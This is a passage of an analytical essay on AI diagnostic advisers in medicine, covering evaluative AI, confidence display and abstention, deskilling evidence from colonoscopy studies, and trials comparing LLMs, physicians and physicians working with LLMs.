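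Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. The software may narrow the possibilities to a few plausible ones, but the user chooses which to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each one. He argues that recommendations make people fixate on one possibility, and that experts naturally form a hypothesis and then test it. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it did best, better even than those who kept an open mind about every possibility.

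QMR did something similar in the 1980s by assessing a disease that the doctor named. But it did not list the findings that the disease could not explain, which evaluative AI should show. A critiquing system also starts from the clinician's idea, but it judges that idea and comments only when it finds a problem.

### One patient in both formats

In the emergency department example, the scribe mistakenly wrote "several weeks" in the woman's notes. An adviser that makes recommendations might display "Crohn's disease" and give as its reasons her fever, several weeks of pain in the lower right of her abdomen and a sister with the disease. It might also cite a guideline that Crohn's disease often affects that part of the bowel. The doctor could confirm the guideline, the fever and the sister's diagnosis, and feel reassured.

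An evaluative adviser would offer appendicitis and Crohn's disease as possibilities and let the clinician choose which to examine. If he picked appendicitis, the software would show that the main evidence against it is the recorded several weeks of pain. He knows that duration is wrong, so he would correct the record, and the evidence would change.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put numbers on this kind of display with a measure called the weight of evidence:

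weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding with this diagnosis ÷ probability of the finding with the other diagnoses under consideration)

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative weight counts against it. The percentages below are invented, and the weights use natural logarithms.

| Finding | Patients with appendicitis who have it | Patients with Crohn's disease who have it | Weight for appendicitis |
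|---|---|---|---|
| Pain for several weeks (the scribe's error) | 2% | 60% | −3.4 |
| Pain that moved from the navel within a day (the patient's account) | 50% | 5% | +2.3 |
| Sister with Crohn's disease | 2% | 10% | −1.6 |
| Fever | 40% | 40% | 0 |

If the findings are independent within each disease, their weights can be added. With the scribe's error, the total is −5.0, so the findings favour Crohn's disease by 150 to 1. With the patient's own account, the total is +0.7, so they favour appendicitis by 2 to 1. The odds for appendicitis would be higher if it is more common than Crohn's disease among such patients.

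The recommendation also mentioned the several weeks of pain, so an alert doctor could have caught the mistake in either format. The evaluative display makes this easier because it shows that the diagnosis depends on one fact. It would not help a doctor who never examined appendicitis as a possible diagnosis, or one who had not heard how the pain began. The calculation also compares a diagnosis only with the others on the list. If the patient has a disease that isn't listed, the evidence can strongly favour one of the wrong ones, much as INTERNIST-I could reach a wrong diagnosis by elimination.

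An LLM would probably give its evidence in prose, without calculating weights, and might find more evidence for whatever diagnosis the doctor suggested. The software in Everett's trial repeated physicians' diagnoses after seeing them. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that clinicians' input can make an AI system's recommendations better or worse.

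### Tests of evaluative AI

Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price, but no prediction. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the 12 houses. When the model was wrong, people who hadn't seen its prediction gave the same answer as the model 53.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for those who had. But when the model was right, they also disagreed with it more often, 24.4% of the time compared with 17.8%. Overall, the group without predictions made slightly better estimates and took no longer.

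That trade-off was worthwhile because the model was wrong so often. If the same rates held for a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, the format would cause more errors than it prevented. The threshold may be lower, since someone who rejects a wrong answer can choose another wrong one. Good diagnostic advisers may well be right more often than that.

Hiding the prediction also gives little protection when all the evidence points the wrong way, because the evidence then amounts to a recommendation. The evidence for one house strongly favoured a medium price, and every participant chose medium, but the true price was high.

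Kornowicz found no benefit. Participants estimated whether each of four people earned more than the median income, with a bonus for accuracy. Those in the evaluative group could click to see the evidence for and against, but they engaged with it only superficially and made no better decisions than other participants. Showing the evidence only on request gives users more control, as Tim Miller wanted, but it also lets them ignore it. Miller had acknowledged this risk, and that the format would probably demand more mental effort.

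Neither experiment involved diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses the approach in a longitudinal clinical case study. There seems to be no controlled trial of the full format with clinicians. Clinicians also may not always want it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, they wanted AI to confirm what they were doing when guidelines largely settled the decision, and were open to help with their reasoning only when they considered a patient complex. A doctor who has mistaken a complex case for a simple one might therefore never look at the evidence.

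### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure is much quicker to read than an explanation or a citation. To be useful, it must be calibrated, meaning that answers marked 90% are right about nine times in ten. It must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An adviser that is right for 85 of every 100 patients and displays "85%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its figure doesn't help the doctor decide which patients to examine again.

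Suppose the same adviser marks 60 answers as 95% certain and 40 as 70% certain, and both figures are accurate, so three of the first group and 12 of the second are wrong. A doctor who rechecks only the 40 less certain answers will see 12 of the 15 errors. If the labels are unrelated to accuracy, those 40 answers will contain only about six of the errors. The other nine or so will be labelled 95% certain, which gives the doctor a reason not to recheck them.

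In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 health professionals worried about AI that is wrong but sounds certain. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually detectable, partly because the doctor sounds unsure. An LLM's prose may have no such sign, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

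A well-calibrated figure can also distort judgement. The radiologists in Fogliato's study gave too much weight to whether a finding's score had just passed the threshold for a flag. Tim Miller warns that probabilities may make users fixate on the likeliest option, and suggests showing a short list of plausible options without figures. Kornowicz cites a 2024 experiment in which such lists helped people classify images more accurately. The trial by Xu and colleagues can't show what confidence figures contribute in diagnosis, because no group saw the predictions without them.

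### When the adviser declines to answer

Software can also abstain, withholding an answer that is too likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues, whose small models were unanimously wrong on 100 of 746 examination questions, designed a rule for when to abstain. A unanimous answer is more likely to pass if the model keeps it when shown contrary evidence and if the reasons given in its eight attempts support one another. The researchers set a maximum error rate of 15% and used questions with known answers to find the most permissive cut-off that a statistical test showed would stay within that limit.

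On average, the rule answered about 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% without it. At those rates, it would answer about 413 of the 746 questions, with 37 errors. The 333 withheld answers would include the other 63 errors, but also about 270 correct answers, roughly four of every five withheld.

Whether withholding an answer helps a patient depends on what the doctor does next. If the doctor would get fewer than 81% of the questions with withheld answers right, following those answers would have been better. This is quite possible, because questions that are hard for software are often hard for people too. Showing the answer with a clear warning might then be better than withholding it, though Wang and colleagues tested neither option with clinicians.

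The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. A hospital with different patients would have to test the rule on its own cases, and even then the guarantee would cover the average error rate, not any particular patient. A doctor who knows that the software abstains when in doubt may also trust its remaining answers more, although about one in eleven of them was wrong in this test.

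## What long use does to diagnostic skill

When an AI adviser abstains, doctors have to diagnose the patient alone, and how well they do so depends partly on how often they have done it before. Their ability to judge the adviser's answers also depends partly on that practice. A commit-first workflow can make them write down their own diagnosis before they see the adviser's, but it can't ensure that their diagnosis is good.

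Deskilling is the loss of an ability that people stop practising once a machine takes over the task. In the earlier example, the clinician is right about 70 of 100 patients and the adviser about 85, with independent errors. On average, the clinician is right about 10.5 of the 15 patients the adviser gets wrong. If years of reading the software's list lower the clinician's own accuracy to 50%, that figure falls to 7.5. The two then disagree about 50 patients instead of 36, and the adviser is right in 85% of the disagreements instead of 71%. A clinician who notices this will sensibly defer more often, and so get even less practice.

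### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), describes operators in industrial plants who watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers tended to think of operators as unreliable, so they automated whatever they could and left operators the rest. Operators then had to step in after long periods without practice, when the plant was malfunctioning and running it took more skill than normal.

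Bainbridge thought that manual skills deteriorate when they aren't used, so a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, and that seldom-used knowledge becomes hard to recall. Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing, and those on manual control sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one up. A doctor who has taken the history himself has a similar picture of the patient, but one who has only read the scribe's note and the LLM's list must start building it when the list begins to look wrong.

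She thought lectures would not solve the problem, because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. She also saw that the first generation of automated plants was monitored by former manual operators, whose skills later operators would not have. Medicine may be in a similar position now, since today's senior doctors learned to diagnose before LLMs existed.

The comparison with medicine is loose because a plant operator might have nothing to do but watch, while a doctor with an adviser still meets the patient and can work out every case, including the easy ones. The German trainees who said they formed their own ideas before consulting an LLM would lose little practice if they really worked that way. Bainbridge also argued largely from how skills work in general, so whether doctors lose theirs needs to be measured.

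### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy is convenient for studying how long use affects skill because it has a standard score, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged over 27 years of experience. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the software arrived with three months after, leaving out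 each centre's first 100 examinations after its arrival.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

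In the second period, doctors found more adenomas with the software than without it, but neither rate reached the rate in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of such software, because doctors in the unaided group may already have grown used to having it.

Another possible explanation for the two low rates is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, although more of them were men, which should have pushed the rate up. The centres also became much busier after Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*,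 thought that fatigue or lack of time could have lowered the rate. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop anyway.

Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues makes this plausible, because endoscopists moved their eyes less when software was marking polyps for them. A doctor who kept that habit without the software would miss polyps while still knowing how to recognise them. A changed habit would probably be much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

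The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous ones. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the study as hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

### Studies in Japan and Norway

Two later studies found no such loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had detection software. The researchers matched similar patients from the two kinds of room, which left 4,712 colonoscopies. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate started at 25% or higher got better at unaided work, while those who started below 25% stayed about the same.

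Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian doctors work without the AI software, then with it, then without it again, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. The seven inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Their gain between the first and third phases disappears after adjustment for differences between the doctors, partly because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the third phase.

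Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software was permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If that explains why the results differed, the loss of skill may wear off. It cannot explain the Japanese result, though, because those doctors also moved between rooms with and without software throughout. The Norwegian study may also have had little loss of skill to detect, because the software did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may hardly have relied on it. The study also ignored the smallest polyps, which such software is best at finding. In Japan, three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a modest loss, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the team included developers of the software.

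Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the Japanese data less favorably. They pointed out that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group examined without the software, and suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The counts in the Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* show a smaller difference. In two groups of 2,356 patients, doctors found 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas without the software, and 16 cancers and 72 high-grade adenomas with it. These counts imply that the published percentages were shares of all growths found, a total that the software had increased by detecting more small ones. The remaining gap in cancers may come from differences between the patients, who were not randomly assigned to the groups.

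There is less evidence from the rest of medicine. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, includes only the Polish study as direct evidence on lost skill, leaving out the Japanese and Norwegian ones. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists about the risk, which measures their concern rather than their performance. Spotting a polyp is also very different from working out why a woman has abdominal pain. Forming hypotheses depends more on recalling knowledge, and the colonoscopy studies cannot show whether that skill fades faster or slower than visual attention.

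### Skills never learned and errors learned

Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* summarises a *New England Journal of Medicine* review that separates deskilling, the loss of a skill already acquired, from two other risks: "never-skilling", the failure to develop a skill, and "mis-skilling", the adoption of the AI's errors.

Never-skilling is harder to detect because a trainee has no earlier performance to compare with. A before-and-after study like the Polish one would miss it. Researchers would have to test people who trained with an adviser and people who trained without one, all working unaided, and compare the two groups.

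*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali and colleagues, 2025) describes how trainees learn by taking on progressively harder cases under supervision. An adviser that always supplies the answer removes much of the difficulty, and perhaps much of the learning. According to Developments Today, an international group has similarly warned in *Nature Medicine* that heavy dependence on AI early in training could keep trainees from developing basic clinical reasoning.

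The available results come mostly from colonoscopy and are more encouraging than the argument. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees and other less experienced doctors detected more adenomas while using the software. It identifies their unaided performance after training as the priority for future research. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) did examine later performance, and reported better results for doctors who had trained with the software than for those who had trained conventionally. But it included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference. Pedersen's inexperienced doctors improved while using the software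 but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards.

Software that marks a polyp may also teach better than software that names a disease. The trainee sees the mark and the polyp together and can learn what to look for. When an LLM writes "Crohn's disease", the trainee misses the reasoning they need to practise, from findings to diagnosis, unless they go back and work through it.

The closest evidence on mis-skilling comes from the drug experiments by Vinas and colleagues, in which physicians in effect learned a false rule from a meaningless AI label, and experience did not correct it. Students would presumably have even less knowledge with which to question the label.

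People may not notice that they are learning errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. Their confidence rose with the AI even in cases where their answer went from right to wrong.

### Skills that medicine has let go

Perhaps any loss of diagnostic skill will not matter. At Newsweek's AI Health Summit in November 2026, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalled worrying about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, because they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology could handle many of those complications without open surgery. He concluded that medicine finds solutions to such problems as long as it works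 towards them (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, make a related case. They prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". A doctor whom software relieves of scanning every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. This is reasonable in principle, but the Polish figures show no sign of the benefit, since detection with the software was no higher than it had been before.

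For AI advisers to replace clinicians' own diagnostic reasoning as keyhole surgery replaced open surgery, there would have to be a way to handle the advisers' failures without that reasoning. In Chehade's account, keyhole surgery became safe to rely on once surgeons could use it to treat complications that had previously required open surgery. The equivalent in diagnosis would be an adviser that reliably detected its own mistakes, or a second system that failed on different patients.

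The people using the new method would also have to be able to tell whether it is working without the old skill. A keyhole surgeon can see on the screen whether the operation is going well, even without ever having done open surgery. But checking a diagnosis takes the same knowledge as making one. Doctors who lose that knowledge can no longer check the diagnosis, so their approval adds nothing.

Someone must also collect the findings. The doctor in the emergency department asked how the pain began because he already suspected the appendix. Software could replace that skill only if it asked such questions itself and examined the patient, as Google's AMIE has begun to do in tests.

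Finally, doctors need to be able to diagnose without the adviser when it fails. A hospital can manage with a few surgeons who still perform open operations, because it seldom needs them all on the same night. But a cyberattack or a failed update could take the adviser away from every doctor at once. Eric Poon of Duke Health told the same summit, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

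Some parts of diagnosis meet these conditions much better than others. Few patients would suffer if doctors forgot how to interpret a blood gas result by hand, as long as the machine was dependable and the hospital had a spare. Working out what is wrong with a new patient does not yet seem to meet the conditions, because it includes noticing when the machine's facts are wrong. Chehade's example is a fair reason not to preserve every old skill, but it is one surgeon's recollection of a change that took many years, during which older colleagues could presumably still do open abdominal surgery.

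### Keeping the skill in use

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled work with the software switched off, and want hospitals to track doctors' results separately with and without it.

Unaided work alone may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software in the second period, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unaided rate was still lower. If the software caused the fall, that practice did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix of aided and unaided work and kept their skill, so the amount of practice cannot be the only factor.

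Doing some colonoscopies without detection software also means missing more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from 20 trials that the software raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic did one colonoscopy in ten without it, about 8 in every 1,000 patients would have no adenomas found when the software would have revealed at least one. The number would be lower if the trials exaggerate the benefit, but the clinic would have to justify the missed adenomas to those patients.

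Doctors usually get no feedback when they work unaided, so one who misses a polyp on a day without the software doesn't find out. The software could run unseen and show its marks before the patient leaves, which would give the doctor both practice and correction. In diagnosis, a commit-first workflow already does something like this on every case, and the patient still benefits from the advice. The improvement in clinicians' first drafts at Penda's clinics is a promising sign that such feedback teaches, though some of the improvement may have come from clinicians writing to suit the software.

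Doctors can also learn an adviser's mistakes from its feedback. The surgeon's report on the appendix is better feedback than the LLM's opinion of the diagnosis, and a hospital could send it automatically to the doctor who first saw the patient. Emergency doctors often never hear what happened to their patients afterwards, so this might be worth doing even where nobody uses AI.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes an adviser that adjusts its help to the clinician. It would ask for the clinician's provisional diagnoses and confidence before showing its own list, and would offer more or less support depending on how the clinician had recently handled similar cases. In urgent cases, such as a suspected stroke or a dangerously high potassium level, it would show everything immediately. Clinicians could also choose to see the list without answering first. The exception for urgent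 cases is sensible, but letting clinicians skip the questions may undo much of the benefit of asking them, since tired doctors would probably skip them most. The design has no test results.

Simulated cases pose no risk to patients, but Bainbridge warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Medicine has an advantage here because hospitals hold records of real patients whose diagnosis eventually became clear. Hospitals could select the cases the adviser got wrong and have doctors work through them, first alone and then with the faulty advice. This would exercise the ability that RSR measures and show whether it was declining.

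AI can also provide the practice, by playing the patient or commenting on a student's technique. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* brings together randomised trials of such teaching for medical students, residents and nursing students. The trials measure outcomes such as examination scores, history-taking and procedure times. These are reasonable tests of a course, but a student who does well on them could still stop reasoning independently after two years on a ward where an LLM always answers first.

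Supervisors could watch for that. The *New England Journal of Medicine* review proposes a routine called DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement. Supervisor and trainee discuss the trainee's use of AI along with the case, so the supervisor can check whether the trainee can defend the diagnosis without AI.

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws on aviation, goes further and suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. That would protect the early years of practice if hospitals could stop trainees from using AI on their phones. But Orzeszko's six doctors are a small reason for caution, since those who learned with the software seem to have done better later without a delay. A training programme could find out whether a delay helps by giving some trainees access from the start and others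 only after a year, then testing all of them without AI at the end.

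## Whether the clinician's judgement still improves the diagnosis

Keeping doctors' diagnostic skills in use has drawbacks, and it is worthwhile only if doctors' own reasoning still improves diagnoses. There is a serious argument that it often doesn't. LLMs working alone now diagnose written cases better than physicians do, and physicians who use an LLM often do no better than the LLM alone. If the same is true in ordinary care, some patients miss out on a correct diagnosis when a hospital protects its doctors' independent judgement.

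### AI alone and physicians alone

The argument became prominent with the trial by Goh and colleagues, who recruited 50 physicians in late 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. The cases came from the 105 on which Berner and colleagues had tested QMR and three rival programs in 1994. They were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, its median score was 92%.

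The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of physicians ran from −4 to 8 points. Sánchez points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4's lead is also uncertain. It comes from three runs on six cases, and the interval for its advantage over physicians with conventional resources was 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined GPT-4's prompt beforehand, whereas the physicians had to write their own. The scoring also gave points for spelling out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM can do in seconds but would take a doctor much of the hour.

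Newer models have done better. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models from late 2024, o1-preview and o1. It reused five cases from a second trial by Goh's group, on managing patients' care. According to the 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, o1-preview's median score on these cases was 86%. GPT-4 alone had scored 42%, physicians using GPT-4 41%, and physicians with conventional resources 34%.

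The team also studied 79 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They gave o1 and two senior physicians the text of each patient's record at three points in time and asked for a differential diagnosis each time. Two other physicians rated the lists and could rarely tell which ones came from software. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

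| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

According to the medical reference service epocrates, the version published in *Science* covers 76 patients, with triage figures of 67.1% for o1 and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. The published title no longer includes the word "superhuman". On admission, o1 led the better physician by only three patients out of 79, which could easily be chance.

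OpenAI has since released much stronger models. In an October 2026 benchmark of eight models on 300 published cases, Bokov and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the best second opinions on every measure. They compared the models only with one another, so the size of the current gap between models and doctors is unknown, but it is unlikely to have narrowed.

### Physicians working with AI

A few trials have measured physicians alone, physicians with AI, and AI alone on the same cases. In ALLIANCE, one of the most recent, Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM that European regulators have certified for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports the trial's results. In the table below, the ALLIANCE figures are the share of cases in which the top diagnosis was correct, and the others are average or median scores for reasoning.

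| Trial | AI system | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, management | GPT-4 | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Everett, diagnosis | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| ALLIANCE, diagnosis | Prof. Valmed | 35% | 33% | 33% |

Physicians with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of these trials. ALLIANCE differs from the others because the software was no better than the physicians to begin with. Its 82 participants, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three published cases of uncommon diseases. With so few cases, a different choice of diseases might have changed the result considerably.

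Physicians who used Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those who used their own resources. Their accuracy rose from 22% before they consulted it to 33% after, which seems to be about as much as the others gained from looking things up. The time saved could help patients if doctors spend it examining them. But the Prof. Valmed group's average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, so they ended up more overconfident than they began.

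The largest recent comparison is about what to do for a patient as well as what is wrong. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a set of 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug, for how much each would help or harm the patient. In April 2026, the researchers asked 101 physicians to write plans for six cases each: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. They scored each plan with a standard formula:

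F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the specialists considered appropriate, and recall is the share of all appropriate actions that the plan included. Severe mistakes counted 24 times as much as mild ones.

Physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than leading LLMs working alone. Those who used the GPT-5.4 assistant sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Some of the gap may come from how physicians wrote their plans, because the automatic grader usually counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the missing actions were patient advice and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without writing them in a plan.

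Pooled results are less clear than the individual trials suggest. A meta-analysis of human–LLM collaboration by Wang and colleagues found ten eligible studies up to June 2025, but only two measured accuracy in ways that could be combined. From those two, it estimated that clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians alone, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, was too wide to show whether the LLM helped. Two other studies gave an average gain of 4.9 points in diagnostic and management scores, though a new study could plausibly find anything from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. In the studies that tested clinicians alone, the LLM alone and the two together, clinicians with an LLM did not always beat the LLM alone.

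In *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Feuerriegel reports a larger analysis, covering 15 studies and 498 physicians. LLM assistance improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations, a small but more certain benefit. At that effect size, the average physician with an LLM would do better than about 58% of physicians without one.

Human-AI teams sometimes diagnose more accurately than either member alone. In the trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM outperformed both unaided students and the LLM alone. This is a problem for the argument against independent judgement, since students presumably have less knowledge to add than physicians do. Perhaps the LLM's mistakes in those cases were easy to spot, or students were more willing than physicians to take its advice when it was right.

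### Friedman's theorem

In 2009 Charles Friedman proposed a "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics, the study of how to use information in medicine and biology. It holds that a person working in partnership with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. The theorem has no mathematical proof and works more as a standard, by which a resource fails if it doesn't make its user better. Randolph Miller wanted developers to apply the same test to programs like QMR.

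Friedman's standard doesn't compare the assisted clinician with the adviser alone. That hardly mattered for QMR, which left the right diagnosis off its list in a large share of hard cases, but it matters now. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the adviser met Friedman's standard because it made both Ahmed and Brown more accurate, but each was still right about two fewer patients than the adviser alone.

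Both results are common in research outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from many fields. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Friedman was therefore usually right, but the person or the AI alone would often have done better still.

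Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, propose a stronger version of the theorem, in which a health system that keeps learning how best to combine people and AI will outperform either alone. This is partly true by definition. A system that is free to divide the work can always leave everything to the AI, so at its best it can't do worse than the AI. It does better only if it can identify cases in which a clinician adds something. Payne and colleagues argue that clinicians contribute ethical reasoning and an understanding of context, but their article has no data on how often these change a diagnosis.

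### Findings that somebody had to notice

The evidence that AI outperforms physicians comes almost entirely from written cases, in which a clinician has already gathered the findings. If the emergency doctor's note says the pain began at the navel that morning and then moved, an LLM that diagnoses appendicitis is relying on a question the doctor asked. Goh and colleagues make this point about their own trial, and warn that its results do not support using LLMs without a physician's oversight.

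The Boston emergency records were a harder test because they were real and nobody had edited them for the study. But nurses and doctors had written them, and the two physicians whom o1 outperformed also worked from text, without seeing the patient. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release that described the task as making emergency room decisions, when it was giving a blinded second opinion.

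*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on what happens when no clinician gathers the findings. In a study of 1,298 members of the public, three LLMs identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given the written description. When people described the same scenarios to the LLMs in their own words, they identified the relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without an LLM. The models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but people did not include it in their final answers.

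Those models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and a doctor would describe a patient better than most people describe themselves. The more worrying result comes from 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. When the researchers cut the available history from 100% to 20%, the share of cases that a model flagged as not yet possible to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. A good doctor with a fifth of the history would ask more questions before deciding.

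Other results suggest that LLMs perform well when information is missing. o1's lead over the physicians was greatest at triage, when the record contained the least information. Yet an evaluation of 21 LLMs, summarised in epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026), found that they did relatively well on final diagnoses but consistently struggled with the differential diagnosis. These results are compatible, because a model can produce a far from complete differential and still do better than a physician reading the same sparse record.

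Software that interviews patients may remove much of this objection. When actors played the patients, Google's AMIE asked about more warning signs than clinicians did. In its study of real patients in Boston, however, each patient had a single main complaint and clinic staff had already established that nobody needed emergency care, so a woman with acute appendicitis would have been excluded. There is good evidence that AI diagnoses better than physicians from written findings, but much less that it can collect those findings from an acutely ill patient.

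### Errors that an average can hide

Suppose that an LLM misdiagnoses 10 of 100 patients with abdominal pain and a doctor misdiagnoses 20. The LLM's mistakes include sending home three patients who need an operation that night, and the doctor's include sending home one. The LLM is more accurate, but the doctor does less harm if one missed emergency is worse than six lesser mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs' advantage is smaller for dangerous conditions. In 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of must-not-miss diagnoses that o1-preview listed at triage. Its median was 92%, not significantly higher than the physicians', although it wrote up its reasoning far better than they did. With only 18 cases, a real advantage could have gone undetected.

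Wu and colleagues found that following an AI system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test. These are hard for a doctor to catch because an incomplete plan looks much like a complete one. But the study also provides evidence against the idea that physicians are safer, because even with AI they scored lower than leading LLMs alone on a measure that weighted severe errors heavily.

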